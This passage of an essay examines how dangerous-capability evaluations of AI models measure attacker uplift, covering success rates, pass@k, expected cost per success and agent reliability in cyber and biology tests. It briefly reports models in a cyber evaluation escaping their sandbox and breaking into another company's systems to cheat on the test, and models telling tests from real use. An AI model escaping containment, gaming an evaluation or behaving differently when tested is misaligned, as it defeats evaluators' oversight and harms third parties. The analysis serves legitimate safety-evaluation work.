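# Success rates, attacker uplift and the testing of dangerous AI capabilities

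## What uplift means, and why attackers may need less reliability

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or can help a person do it. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons or attacks on computer systems. The cheapest kind is a set of questions with known answers, such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. In other tests, the model works as an agent, using software tools against a practice target. In red teaming, experts try by hand to get dangerous material out of a model. The slowest kind is a trial in which researchers give the model to some participants but not to the rest (the control group), and compare how well the two groups do the same task.

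AI companies run such tests on their own models before release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run them, as do outside testers such as the nonprofit METR and the security firm Irregular. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a news article from around the start of 2025, reported that METR's Lawrence Chan thought companies were implicitly relying on low scores to justify release. The reasoning was that a model that could not pass a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a weapon. But the scores did not stay low. One benchmark of biology skills came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on fixing errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access.

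Test results now have much larger consequences. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices (people without training in the field) trying to develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. These commonly set thresholds, which are capability levels at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on which biology questions models should refuse, reports that Anthropic has since put safeguards equivalent to its third safety level on Claude Opus 4.8, and that OpenAI has classed GPT-5.5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. Underestimating a model's capabilities can lead to its public release without the safeguards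 it needs, while overestimating them can deny legitimate biologists and security engineers a useful tool.

### Success rate and reliability

An attempt is one complete try at a task by a model, or by a person using one. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports an experiment in which four models each tried 100 times to break into the same deliberately vulnerable machine. Gemini succeeded 85 times, Claude Sonnet 61, GPT-4o-mini 56 and Qwen 25.

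Even a simple success rate depends on what the testers count. All 39 of Claude's failures were service outages, which the test software did not retry. An attacker would presumably have waited and tried again. Qwen stopped too early in 52 runs, but in 51 of them it had already broken into one or two of the machine's services. If the researchers had counted any break-in as a success, Qwen's total would have risen from 25 to at least 76.

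Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when someone uses it again and again, and an average can hide it completely. Suppose a model scores 50% over ten tasks. It may solve five of them every time and the other five never, or it may solve each of the ten in half of its runs. An office would much rather have the model that always solves the same five, since the staff can learn which jobs to hand over. A person with time to repeat gets more from the erratic model, because all ten tasks are within reach sooner or later. (The field has a measure for this, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.)

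### Uplift is a comparison

Whether a success rate is worrying depends on the threat actor, which is the kind of attacker that a test assumes. Testers describe threat actors by their skill, money, time and tolerance of failure. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses a gate to represent the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder to represent the actor's expertise, money, materials and access. AI can add some rungs to the ladder but not others. A model that explains uranium enrichment adds almost nothing for a person without centrifuges, but it may add a good deal for a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry.

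Uplift is how much better an actor does with the AI than with the tools they already had. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes expressing it as a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference.

Measuring uplift as a ratio, rather than as a difference in percentage points, affects which gains look large. Suppose AI raises one group's success rate from 2% to 4% and another's from 50% to 52%. Both gain two percentage points, but the first group's rate doubles while the second's rises by a twenty-fifth. Which measure is better depends on the question. Somebody worried about the total number of attacks should look at the points, because if a thousand people each try once, twenty more succeed in either case. The ratio is more useful for one person who means to keep trying until something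 works, because the average number of tries falls from 50 to 25 in the first group and from 2 to about 1.9 in the second.

However, ratios are unstable when the baseline success rate is near zero, as it is in the interesting cases. If someone succeeds with the AI and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. This is sound if the true baseline is zero, but a small trial cannot establish that. With twenty novices in each group, one lucky success with the AI and none without it would produce an infinite ratio.

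Uplift also depends on what the actor "already had", which is usually taken to mean the internet. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its threshold at "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. But those tools now include last year's AI models, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many thresholds don't specify whether people in the baseline have AI help. The same paper finds that organisations use the word "uplift" differently. RAND, a research institute, has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK institute has used it for help to bad actors in causing real-world harm. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the change from one model version to the next. Comparing each model only with its predecessor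 is risky, because each step can look small while the total gain over using a search engine keeps growing.

### Why a low score may be enough

With these terms in place, the argument that test scores can make AI look safer than it is takes three lines:

1. Honest users need most of a model's outputs to be right.
2. Attackers can discard the failures and keep one success.
3. So a success rate too low for useful work may be high enough for harm.

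*Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, by the security blogger bulutmf, makes nearly the same case. When a defender's AI invents a detail, analysts waste hours on it, and when it misjudges an alarm, it may shut off the wrong machine. An attacker can ask for twenty drafts and throw nineteen away. bulutmf's example is an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the company's model did most of the work and sometimes invented credentials. The same mistakes would have made a defender's queue of incidents unreliable. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* uses similar reasoning. The testers scored models by expected cost per success, including the money spent on failed attempts, because they think this is what matters to an attacker who can retry without consequence and needs to succeed only occasionally.

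The claim about honest users is true of most work but not all of it. bulutmf mentions Big Sleep, a Google project in which a model suggested possible flaws in software, and other tools and human reviewers checked the suggestions. Defenders there were discarding failures too, so whether someone can tolerate failures does not depend only on whether their intentions are good or bad.

The claim about attackers matters more to the argument and is also easier to doubt. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) raises the objection that real attacks often demand robustness, stealth and discipline, so attackers may not want a tool that is costly or prone to failure. It rejects this objection on the grounds that many criminal tools were unreliable at first and still paid off at scale. That seems right for crimes that consist of thousands of cheap attempts, but it is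 less convincing for an intrusion into one well-guarded network, where a clumsy failure may end the operation. Repetition also doesn't help if the model has no chance of success, or if the attacker cannot tell which of twenty outputs is the good one.

If the argument does hold for some attackers, the wording of safety policies matters. The biological threshold in the framework quoted above applies when a model would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. Perhaps the drafters only wanted to exclude flukes. Read literally, though, the threshold would not cover a model that helped a non-expert succeed one time in ten, even though that success rate would be catastrophic.

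The underlying idea is much older than AI. Security people often say that the attacker has to succeed only once, and the defender every time. An early form of this comes from the US Air Force. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) considered the "tiger teams" that tried to break into military computers, and concluded that a team's failure to get in would leave the system's security unknown and be no basis for calling it secure. Schell, the officer who managed that study, wrote for a wider readership in *Computer Security* (1979) that the designer must try to find and patch every hole, "while the enemy need find (and exploit) but one remaining hole".

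Schell was writing about holes in a system, not a tool that fails nine times in ten, but a search for one hole also consists mostly of failures. Schell noted that attackers could perfect their methods on a similar computer of their own, with less risk that anyone would notice. They don't have that protection on the real target, where failed attempts can leave signs of an intruder. TaoSecurity's blog post *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) pairs the old saying with its reverse, that the defender needs to detect only one such sign to start responding.

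### Why a high score may not be

The opposite argument is that test scores exaggerate the danger, because passing a test is a long way from causing harm. The best evidence for this comes from biology, where CSIS compares two results. In one study, people without expertise who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a piece of virus work, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of practical steps. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words.

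Odds are successes divided by failures, so "4.7 times the odds" does not mean 4.7 times the success rate. It would take a group from a 2% success rate to about 9%, but from 50% to only about 82%, which is less than double. The trial found no significant effect, but there may still be one. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a claim of safety needs a test showing that any effect falls within limits set in advance, because in this field a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm.

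Some tests may not measure what their names suggest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a model can solve the tasks in certain benchmarks on genetic sequences from simple statistics, such as the length of the sequence, without a deeper understanding of biology. Computer security tests can have a milder problem. Wiz Research and Irregular gave their models targets where success was unmistakable, and acknowledge that this favors AI; performance fell when the models had to decide where to look.

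The gap between succeeding on a test and causing real harm varies by field, though, and in computer security it can disappear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to find information that would help them cheat on the test.

The two arguments can both be right because they apply to different tests. The argument from discarded failures is about how often a model succeeds, while the opposing argument is about what it has succeeded at. A score of 90% on a biology quiz measures knowledge, and a novice with all of that knowledge may still be unable to do the work. An agent that takes over a realistic, defended network in one run out of ten has done the harmful task itself, and the 10% success rate understates what a patient attacker could get from it.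 Scores can also be low because of how the model behaves when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could allow dangerous capabilities to go undetected.

The same test can overstate a model's ability in one way and understate it in another. The score may be too high because no defenders were watching the practice network, and also too low because the testers allowed only one short attempt per task, when an attacker might be willing to pay for fifty.

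## Repeated attempts and the cost of one success

Making many attempts and discarding the failures was an ordinary way to use AI before anyone worried about attackers doing it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote short programs, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one try at each. With 100 tries at each, it produced at least one program that passed the automatic checks for 70.2% of them.

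The second figure is the model's pass@k with k set to 100. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two both fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case there is at least one success, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a counterpart for work that has to go right every time. They were testing AI agents as customer service staff for a simulated shop and a simulated airline, where many customers make the same request. Their measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed:

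pass^k = p^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 0.95^60, or about 5%, chance of failing 60 times in a row, so it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that succeeds 95% of the time has the same 5% chance of getting 60 tasks in a row right. To have a 95% chance of a perfect record, it would need a success rate of about 99.9%.

Testers have to estimate p. Chen and colleagues warn that putting the success rate from a test into the formula gives a biased answer. For example, if the true rate is 5% and testers make ten attempts, they will see no successes about 60% of the time, and the formula will then give zero however large k is. Chen and colleagues instead ran each problem 200 times and calculated what share of all possible sets of k runs contained at least one success.

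The best settings also depend on k, the number of tries. Temperature, for example, controls how varied a model's outputs are. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 with one try and 0.8 with a hundred. So a test at the settings that suit ordinary users may understate what someone could get out of many tries.

### Why pass@k flatters a product

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that pass@k can make almost anything look good. The example is a twenty-sided die that "passes" when it lands on one particular face. The die passes only 5% of the time, but its pass@100, the chance of at least one pass in 100 rolls, is 99.4%. A customer who gets one good result in ten tries concludes that the product is junk. Schmid (2025), in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, makes the same point with an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time.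 Its pass@3 is 97%, but its chance of serving three passengers in a row correctly is only 34%.

This is a good objection to using pass@k to measure products, because a passenger with the wrong ticket gets nothing from the next passenger's success, but it doesn't carry over to risk assessment. Pass@k fits an attacker who needs one working result and loses only the price of another run when an attempt fails. For that attacker, the single-attempt success rate makes the model look safer than it is. Brooker accepts pass@k where tasks are simple, a reliable check exists and no human is involved, and some automated attacks may meet those conditions.

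The objection is still partly right. If k, the number of attempts, is large enough, any success rate above zero makes at least one success nearly certain. A large k can therefore exaggerate a danger, just as it can oversell a product, so a risk assessment should set k to a number of attempts that the threat actor could plausibly make.

In its system card for GPT-5.2 (the report published with the model), OpenAI used different values of k for different tests. For hacking puzzles it reported pass@12. For simulated networks it counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials, so a scenario with a 5% success rate per trial would pass 56% of the time. For a test on flaws in real web applications it used pass@1, partly because consistency makes an attack cheaper and defenders may notice attempts made at scale.

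### Easy targets and impossible ones

Both formulas assume that p is the same for every attempt. Suppose instead that a model succeeds 10% of the time on half of all targets and never on the rest. Its average success rate is still 5%, but 60 attempts at a randomly chosen target now have only about a 50% chance of at least one success, because they almost always produce one on the first kind of target and never on the second. The attempts at any one target are still independent, so the error comes from using the average over all targets as the rate for each.

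*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that putting the average success rate into the pass@k formula can overstate the success of repeated attempts but never understate it. The paper also constructs two hypothetical sets of tasks with the same 10% average and the same correlation between attempts. In one set, enough attempts solve every task, while in the other the share solved levels off at about 53%. Testers generally cannot tell from a test of limited length which kind of set they have.

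The effect is large in practice. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) analyzed a coding agent's records of four attempts at each of 500 software repairs. The agent completed 59.7% of the repairs in one attempt and 70.0% within four. If each attempt at every repair had been 59.7% likely to succeed, four attempts would have completed about 97%. Easy repairs succeed early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. For the same reason, each failure is evidence that the target is hard to break. In the example of the two kinds of target, 20 failures in a row cut the chance that the target is breakable from 50% to about 11%.

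Honest users gain from the same unevenness in success rates. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try. At that success rate on every task, it would have completed a task eight times in a row only 2% of the time. The actual figure was about 25%, because it completed some tasks almost every time. In the mirrored example, unevenness can give the honest user the same chance of success as the attacker has against the two kinds of target. A model that is always right on half its jobs and right 90% of the time on the other half still averages 95%, but its chance of doing a randomly chosen job correctly 60 times in a row is about 50%, rather than the 5% it would be if it were right 95% of the time on every job.

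Even when no target is impossible, very hard ones slow progress. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied small models making repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, but the average failure rate across all the problems fell much more slowly. If every target has a 5% success rate per attempt, every 13 or 14 further attempts halve the chance of failure. If the success rates are instead spread evenly between zero and some maximum, halving the average chance of failure eventually requires doubling the total number of attempts.

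Attempts can also affect each other. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the usual estimates of pass@k and pass^k are valid when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. Testers can reset a practice machine after every run, but a failed attack on a real machine may alert somebody. Earlier failures can also help the attacker. Each retry in Huang's analysis started from scratch, but a person can read what went wrong and change the approach, so later attempts may do better than the formula predicts.

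An average score is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports an average success rate of 28% for that model on CyScenarioBench, a set of long simulated attacks that Irregular runs. The model solved seven of the 11 scenarios at least once, so its average on those seven was about 44%. The four it never solved may be beyond its ability or just very hard, and a handful of failures is too few to tell which. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average of 59% for the newer model, which solved nine of ten scenarios at least once. For an attacker willing to try repeatedly, the number of scenarios solved at least once probably matters more than the average, and a separate success rate for each scenario would be more useful than either.

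### One target, many targets and many actors

An average score is a much better guide to an attacker's chances when any target will do. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example makes one attempt at each of 60 targets, instead of 60 attempts at one. Each target is equally likely to be breakable or not, so each attempt has a 5% chance of success. The probability of at least one success is back to 95%, and the attacker can expect three successes. (This assumes that the targets are chosen separately. If all 60 ran the same software, they might all be breakable or all be safe.) The same model is therefore more useful for breaking into any of many targets than for breaking into a particular one.

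Irregular's *Offense at Scale* explains why attackers may go after more targets. Its argument starts from "attacker scarcity", the limited supply of expert attackers. A software company with 50 employees seldom faces an expert intrusion because experts have more valuable targets, not because it is well defended. If AI makes the expert part of the work cheap, smaller targets become worth attacking. I find this economic argument plausible, although a lower cost in a test doesn't by itself show that attackers have changed their behavior.

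If many people use the same model in the same way against the same target, their combined chance of success is no better than that of one person making all the attempts, and an impossible target stays impossible. But people have different skills and tools, so a large group may include someone who can succeed where the others can't.

Very rare successes also matter when people make a large number of attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that some AI systems handle billions of interactions a day, far more than any tester could practically sample. A task with a success rate of one in a million would almost certainly show no success in a thousand test runs, but ten million attempts by the public would produce about ten successes.

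### Expected cost per success

The number of attempts needed for a success means little unless we know what each attempt costs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that testers report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, one success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost is c/p. In Irregular's simplest example, a task with a 1% success rate and a cost of $1 per run has an expected cost of $100 per success. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used the same ratio to compare models on ordinary questions.

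Irregular also published two cases from its own tests of a leading model:

| Task | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Movement through a network, using a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

Failed runs accounted for most of the cost. The successful runs cost $2.87 and $7.15, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing run can continue until it hits the testers' step limit. That limit was 100 steps in the first task and 1,000 in the second, which explains part of the difference in cost between the tasks.

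Irregular argues that a task with a low success rate should count as practically solved if the cost of getting one success is manageable. I would be more careful about these two figures. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, but 4.16% matches one success in 24, and 1.7% is close to one in 60. If those were the actual counts, one more success would have halved each cost. Spending the expected cost also doesn't guarantee a success. At a 1% success rate, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%.

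The metric explains why the move from 0% to 1% matters most. Going from 50% to 51% hardly changes the expected cost, and going from 1% to 2% halves it, but going from 0% to 1% turns a task that no budget could complete into one that takes a hundred attempts on average. Irregular therefore treats zero successes as a likely limit of the model's capability, and any rate above zero as a matter of what the attacker can afford. It asks testers who report a zero to state how much they spent, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. The move from 0% to 1% is also hard to detect, because a model with a true success rate of 1% will show no successes in 100 runs 37% of the time.

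Measuring cost can also reveal changes that don't affect the success rate. If a new model succeeds as often as the old one but costs a hundredth as much to run, many more people can afford to use it for an attack.

But the cost per solved challenge is misleading without the success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 39 challenges from hacking competitions and counted refusals as failures. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of them at $1.16 per solved challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol's cost was only $0.42, but it solved just 9.4% because it refused 90.6% of the runs, and refusals cost almost nothing. Claude Fable 5 refused every run and scored zero, which reflects its safeguards rather than its underlying ability.

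An average cost can hide variation, just as an average score can. For Huang's coding agent, the cost per completed repair rose from about $0.70 with one attempt to $1.32 with up to four, but the additional repairs from the fourth attempt cost about $10.14 each. The GPT-5.2 system card gives average costs per success of $3.7 to $12.9 for three groups of Irregular's challenges, but these averages cover only the challenges that the model solved.

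Who the attacker is matters here too. In the example of the two kinds of target, someone who tries targets at random needs 20 attempts per success on average. An attacker with only one target needs ten attempts on average if it is breakable, and will never succeed if it isn't. In a crowd, perhaps nobody pays the full expected cost of a success. If 100 people each spend $1 on one attempt at a task with a 1% success rate, they can expect one success between them, though none has spent $100. A threshold based only on what a single actor can afford would miss this.

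Irregular acknowledges that its metric has limits. A skilled group with its own tools may pay less than the testers did, while a novice who can't rebuild the testers' software may pay more. Prices also fall, so a task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Irregular suggests repeating the tests regularly, or reporting the number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) as well as dollars. A larger token budget can also raise the success rate. Practice targets often lack the active defenses of a live system, which would affect both how often an attack succeeds and what it costs. For some attackers, the chance of succeeding within the first few attempts matters more than the expected cost, because detection would have serious consequences or one failed attempt would close the way in.

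## When failures are cheap and success can be checked

How much failure people can tolerate depends more on the task than on whether they mean well. A scammer and a mathematician can both make good use of a model that is usually wrong, because the scammer needs only one victim to pay and the mathematician needs only one proof that a computer accepts. But a chatbot giving medical advice and a spy inside a guarded network can make almost no mistakes.

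A low success rate is tolerable under three conditions:

1. The user can tell a success from a failure.
2. A failure costs the user little.
3. The user can still make another attempt.

Pass@k is a good guide to risk only when all three hold.

### Telling a success from a failure

Some tasks have a built-in way to check success. A fraudster knows whether the money has arrived. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a program check every step, although somebody still has to confirm that the proved statement is the intended one.

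Most checks are less reliable, and an unreliable check is most misleading when successes are rare. Suppose a model produces 1,000 designs, of which 1% work, and a test recognizes every working design but also passes 5% of the bad ones. About 60 designs pass, but only ten of them work, so five out of six apparent successes are false. If half of the designs worked, only about one in 20 of those that passed would be false. Running the test twice helps if its errors are random, because only about 12 designs would pass both times, including the ten that work.

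OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a case of misleading first results. GPT-5 suggested changes to a harmless, routine laboratory procedure, and scientists tested 44 variants over five rounds, measuring each one once. When they retested the best eight, many had smaller effects than before. This is expected, because some of the highest of 44 noisy measurements will be high by luck.

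In computer security, Wiz Research and Irregular hid a unique string of text in each of their practice targets, so finding the string proved that an agent had broken in. Without such a clear signal, the agents tended to report false positives and exaggerate minor findings. The testers also gave an agent a real incident to investigate. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding the cause, while a human who searched more widely found it in about five minutes. The models were from 2025, and the testers don't say how common the false positives were. They think attackers can often define their own clear signal of success, which would remove much of the difficulty.

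### What a failure costs, and who pays

The expected cost per success, c/p, usually includes only the cost of running the attempts (c is the cost of one attempt and p its chance of success). But a failure can also do damage. On average, 1/p − 1 attempts fail for every success. If each failure causes a further loss L, then:

average cost per success = c/p + L(1/p − 1)

Suppose an attempt costs $1. If failures do no damage, raising the success rate from 10% to 90% cuts the average cost per success from $10 to about $1.10. If every failure does $100 of damage, the same improvement cuts that cost from $910 to about $12. The extra reliability therefore saves nearly $900 per success when failures are damaging, compared with about $9 when they are harmless.

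The damage from failures may also fall on someone else. Some organizations pay outsiders who report flaws in their software. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that a language model can write a plausible but false report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it. Someone who sends in 50 reports written by a model may be honest and just hoping for a reward. They can tolerate 49 failures because the reviewers are the ones who spend time checking them.

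### Whether another attempt remains possible

Sometimes a failure ends the whole effort, for example because a guard notices it. Call the chance of this d. Each attempt then either succeeds, with probability p, or fails in a way that ends the effort, with probability (1 − p)d, or leaves the person free to try again. With unlimited money and the same odds every time:

chance of eventual success = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

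With a success rate of 10% per attempt, the chance of eventual success is about 92% if 1% of failures end the effort, but only 18% if half do. Doubling the success rate to 20% raises the first figure only to 96%, but the second to 33%. Attackers who fear detection therefore care about reliability for much the same reason as honest users do.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, adds some practical limits. A failed attempt does an attacker little harm unless it reveals the attacker's methods or equipment. Attackers may also have a deadline, in which case defenders only need to delay them until it passes. An attacker who wants to stay inside a network may have to succeed again each time they are discovered. Dawson and Wood (2026), in *StealthBench*, found that for each of eight models, a success without reckless conduct cost about 1.2 to 1.8 times as much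 as a success of any kind.

### Four kinds of task

Sorting tasks by purpose and by tolerance of failure gives four groups:

| | Tolerates failure | Does not tolerate failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Fraud or intrusion aimed at many weak targets | A covert operation against one guarded target; laboratory work in which each failure costs weeks and may go unnoticed |
| Beneficial | Computer-checked proofs; protein design | Medical advice; automated responses that can shut down live systems |

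Attacks on many weak targets meet all three conditions fairly well, because a failure against one target usually leaves the others available. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues, much as Irregular does, that neglected targets become worth attacking when many AI agents can run in parallel.

Protein design is the best example of useful work in which most attempts fail. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that proteins based on its models' designs had shown evidence of binding to all five chosen targets in laboratory tests. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), says that 35 of the 322 designs tested, or 10.9%, bound their targets. Specialized models had supplied the amino-acid sequences and chosen which candidates to test, so the share among everything GPT-6.2 proposed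 could well be lower. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design tool, reported 19%, though in a different experiment. Either rate is useful because a laboratory can test many designs in one round, so a failed design takes up one place in the batch rather than a week of work.

Failures are a much bigger problem in laboratory work when each attempt has to wait for the last one to finish. A student whose experiment takes three weeks gets about 17 attempts a year, and fewer if an early mistake only shows up at the end. OpenAI chose its GPT-5 experiment partly because it had a clear measure of success and took only one or two days per cycle. The result is therefore weak evidence about slower work without such a measure.

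Medical advice leaves little room for error mainly because patients often can't tell good advice from bad until it has harmed them. A failed automated security response may be obvious but expensive. Lohn's example of a faulty change to live systems is the security company CrowdStrike's 2024 update, which grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many other sectors. An attacker may also be able to trick a defensive agent into shutting down the wrong thing. bulutmf adds that people forgive machines less readily. An analyst who cuts off the wrong computer faces a review, but organizations tend to stop using an AI agent that makes the same mistake.

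*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found a matching difference in how researchers build these systems. Of 35 defensive systems, 85.7% required human approval at some point, compared with 17.0% of 47 offensive ones. These figures reflect how much caution the designers thought prudent, which may be more or less than the tasks need.

People can also change whether a task tolerates failure. A model can safely include some bad diagnoses in a list that a doctor will check, but not in advice it gives directly to a patient. bulutmf recommends something similar for security, which is to let the model propose actions freely but limit what it can do without checks and make its actions reversible. Attackers can practice on a copy of the target, as Schell described in 1979, so that they make most of their mistakes in private.

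### How far reliability has lagged behind capability

A high average score is not enough for tasks that don't tolerate failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four dimensions, which it measures with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | Results for recent models |
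|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, take similar steps and use similar resources | Little improvement; smaller models often matched or beat larger ones |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Near the maximum for most models on tool failures and formats; uneven on rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures | Confidence matched results better; separation improved on only one of two benchmarks |
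| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are | Fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds were still the most common |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, consisted of 165 general office-assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, the customer service test described earlier, cut to 26 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each model did every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.

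For a task with success rate p, their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)^2, and they average this over all tasks. A task's score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A success rate of 80% scores only 0.36. A model that never solves any task gets a perfect score. The researchers intended this because they wanted to separate reliability from ability.

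Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The overall reliability score leaves out safety because averaging could hide rare but severe failures. Users may still see fewer failures than in 2024, since a model can fail half as often as its predecessor while its failures remain just as hard to predict. The finding rests on two benchmarks, each run with one software setup, and on a judgment about how to weight the metrics. GPT-6 came too late to be included.

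Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with a 90% success rate can be a helpful assistant but isn't fit to work alone if nobody can predict its failures. They think AI coding assistants spread despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. If ability keeps growing faster than consistency, tasks where failure is tolerable, including proofs and fraud, will benefit first.

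Predictability may matter even more than consistency here. An agent that could detect its own failures would provide the check that many tasks lack. It could refer a difficult medical question to a doctor, but it could also help an intruder avoid a risky attempt.

### Does spending help attackers more than defenders?

Kassianik and colleagues compared how much extra spending helps attackers and defenders. For attack, they used the 39 hacking challenges described earlier. For defense, they gave agents the logs of two past intrusions in a training exercise and asked 31 questions about what had happened. They ran the models with a limit of $2.10 per task, then used the completed runs to calculate what each model would have scored if stopped at $0.80.

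| Model | Attack score, $0.80 limit → full run | Defense score, $0.80 limit → full run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |

Success on the attack test kept rising with spending, while the strongest defensive agents came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls (searches, commands and similar actions). Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit on the defensive test to $4.20 raised its score by less than one point. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that an attacking agent can use extra money to explore for longer and recover from false starts, while a defending agent often spends it on more searches after it has missed the important evidence.

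This is some evidence that trial and error works better in hacking challenges than in investigations, but it doesn't show that attackers gain more from AI. GPT-5.5 gained more from the larger budget on defense than on attack. Claude Opus 4.8 levelled off on defense at 94% of the available points, so it had little left to gain, and a defender might be glad to reach that score on a small budget. The questions were also old and public. Without any tools or background, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 50.0%, so some models may have been remembering answers.

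Mistakes in the defensive test also had milder consequences than they often do in real defense. An agent that gave a wrong answer received a hint, lost some points and could try again, and no network went down. The test therefore provides little evidence about defensive work where errors do the most damage.

Refusals also complicate the attack scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% because it refused most of the challenges. In later runs, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account, the model scored 87.2%. Other conditions may have changed between the two sets of runs, but a difference that large suggests that a low score doesn't necessarily reflect a lack of ability.

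*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a more direct comparison, in which AI agents attacked and defended the same machines under the same conditions. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) gives the results of 23 such contests. Defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws, and attackers gained entry in 28.3% of cases. But when defenders also had to keep the systems running and stop every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

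The change in the result is more informative than either percentage. Patching a flaw and breaking into a machine are different achievements, so 54.3% and 28.3% are not directly comparable, but the defenders' lead shrank once they had to be reliable. *Certifying Ghosts* interprets the final result as an equilibrium, which is too strong, because 23 contests could easily miss a real advantage for either side. The contests lasted only 15 minutes, too short for the agents to complete multi-stage attacks reliably. The defenders could also patch at once, without the long delays common in places such as hospitals.

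### Advantages on both sides of cyber conflict

Lohn reviewed the literature on cyber conflict and collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The table gives shortened versions, and the entries in a row are not meant as pairs.

| Favors attackers | Favors defenders |
|---|---|
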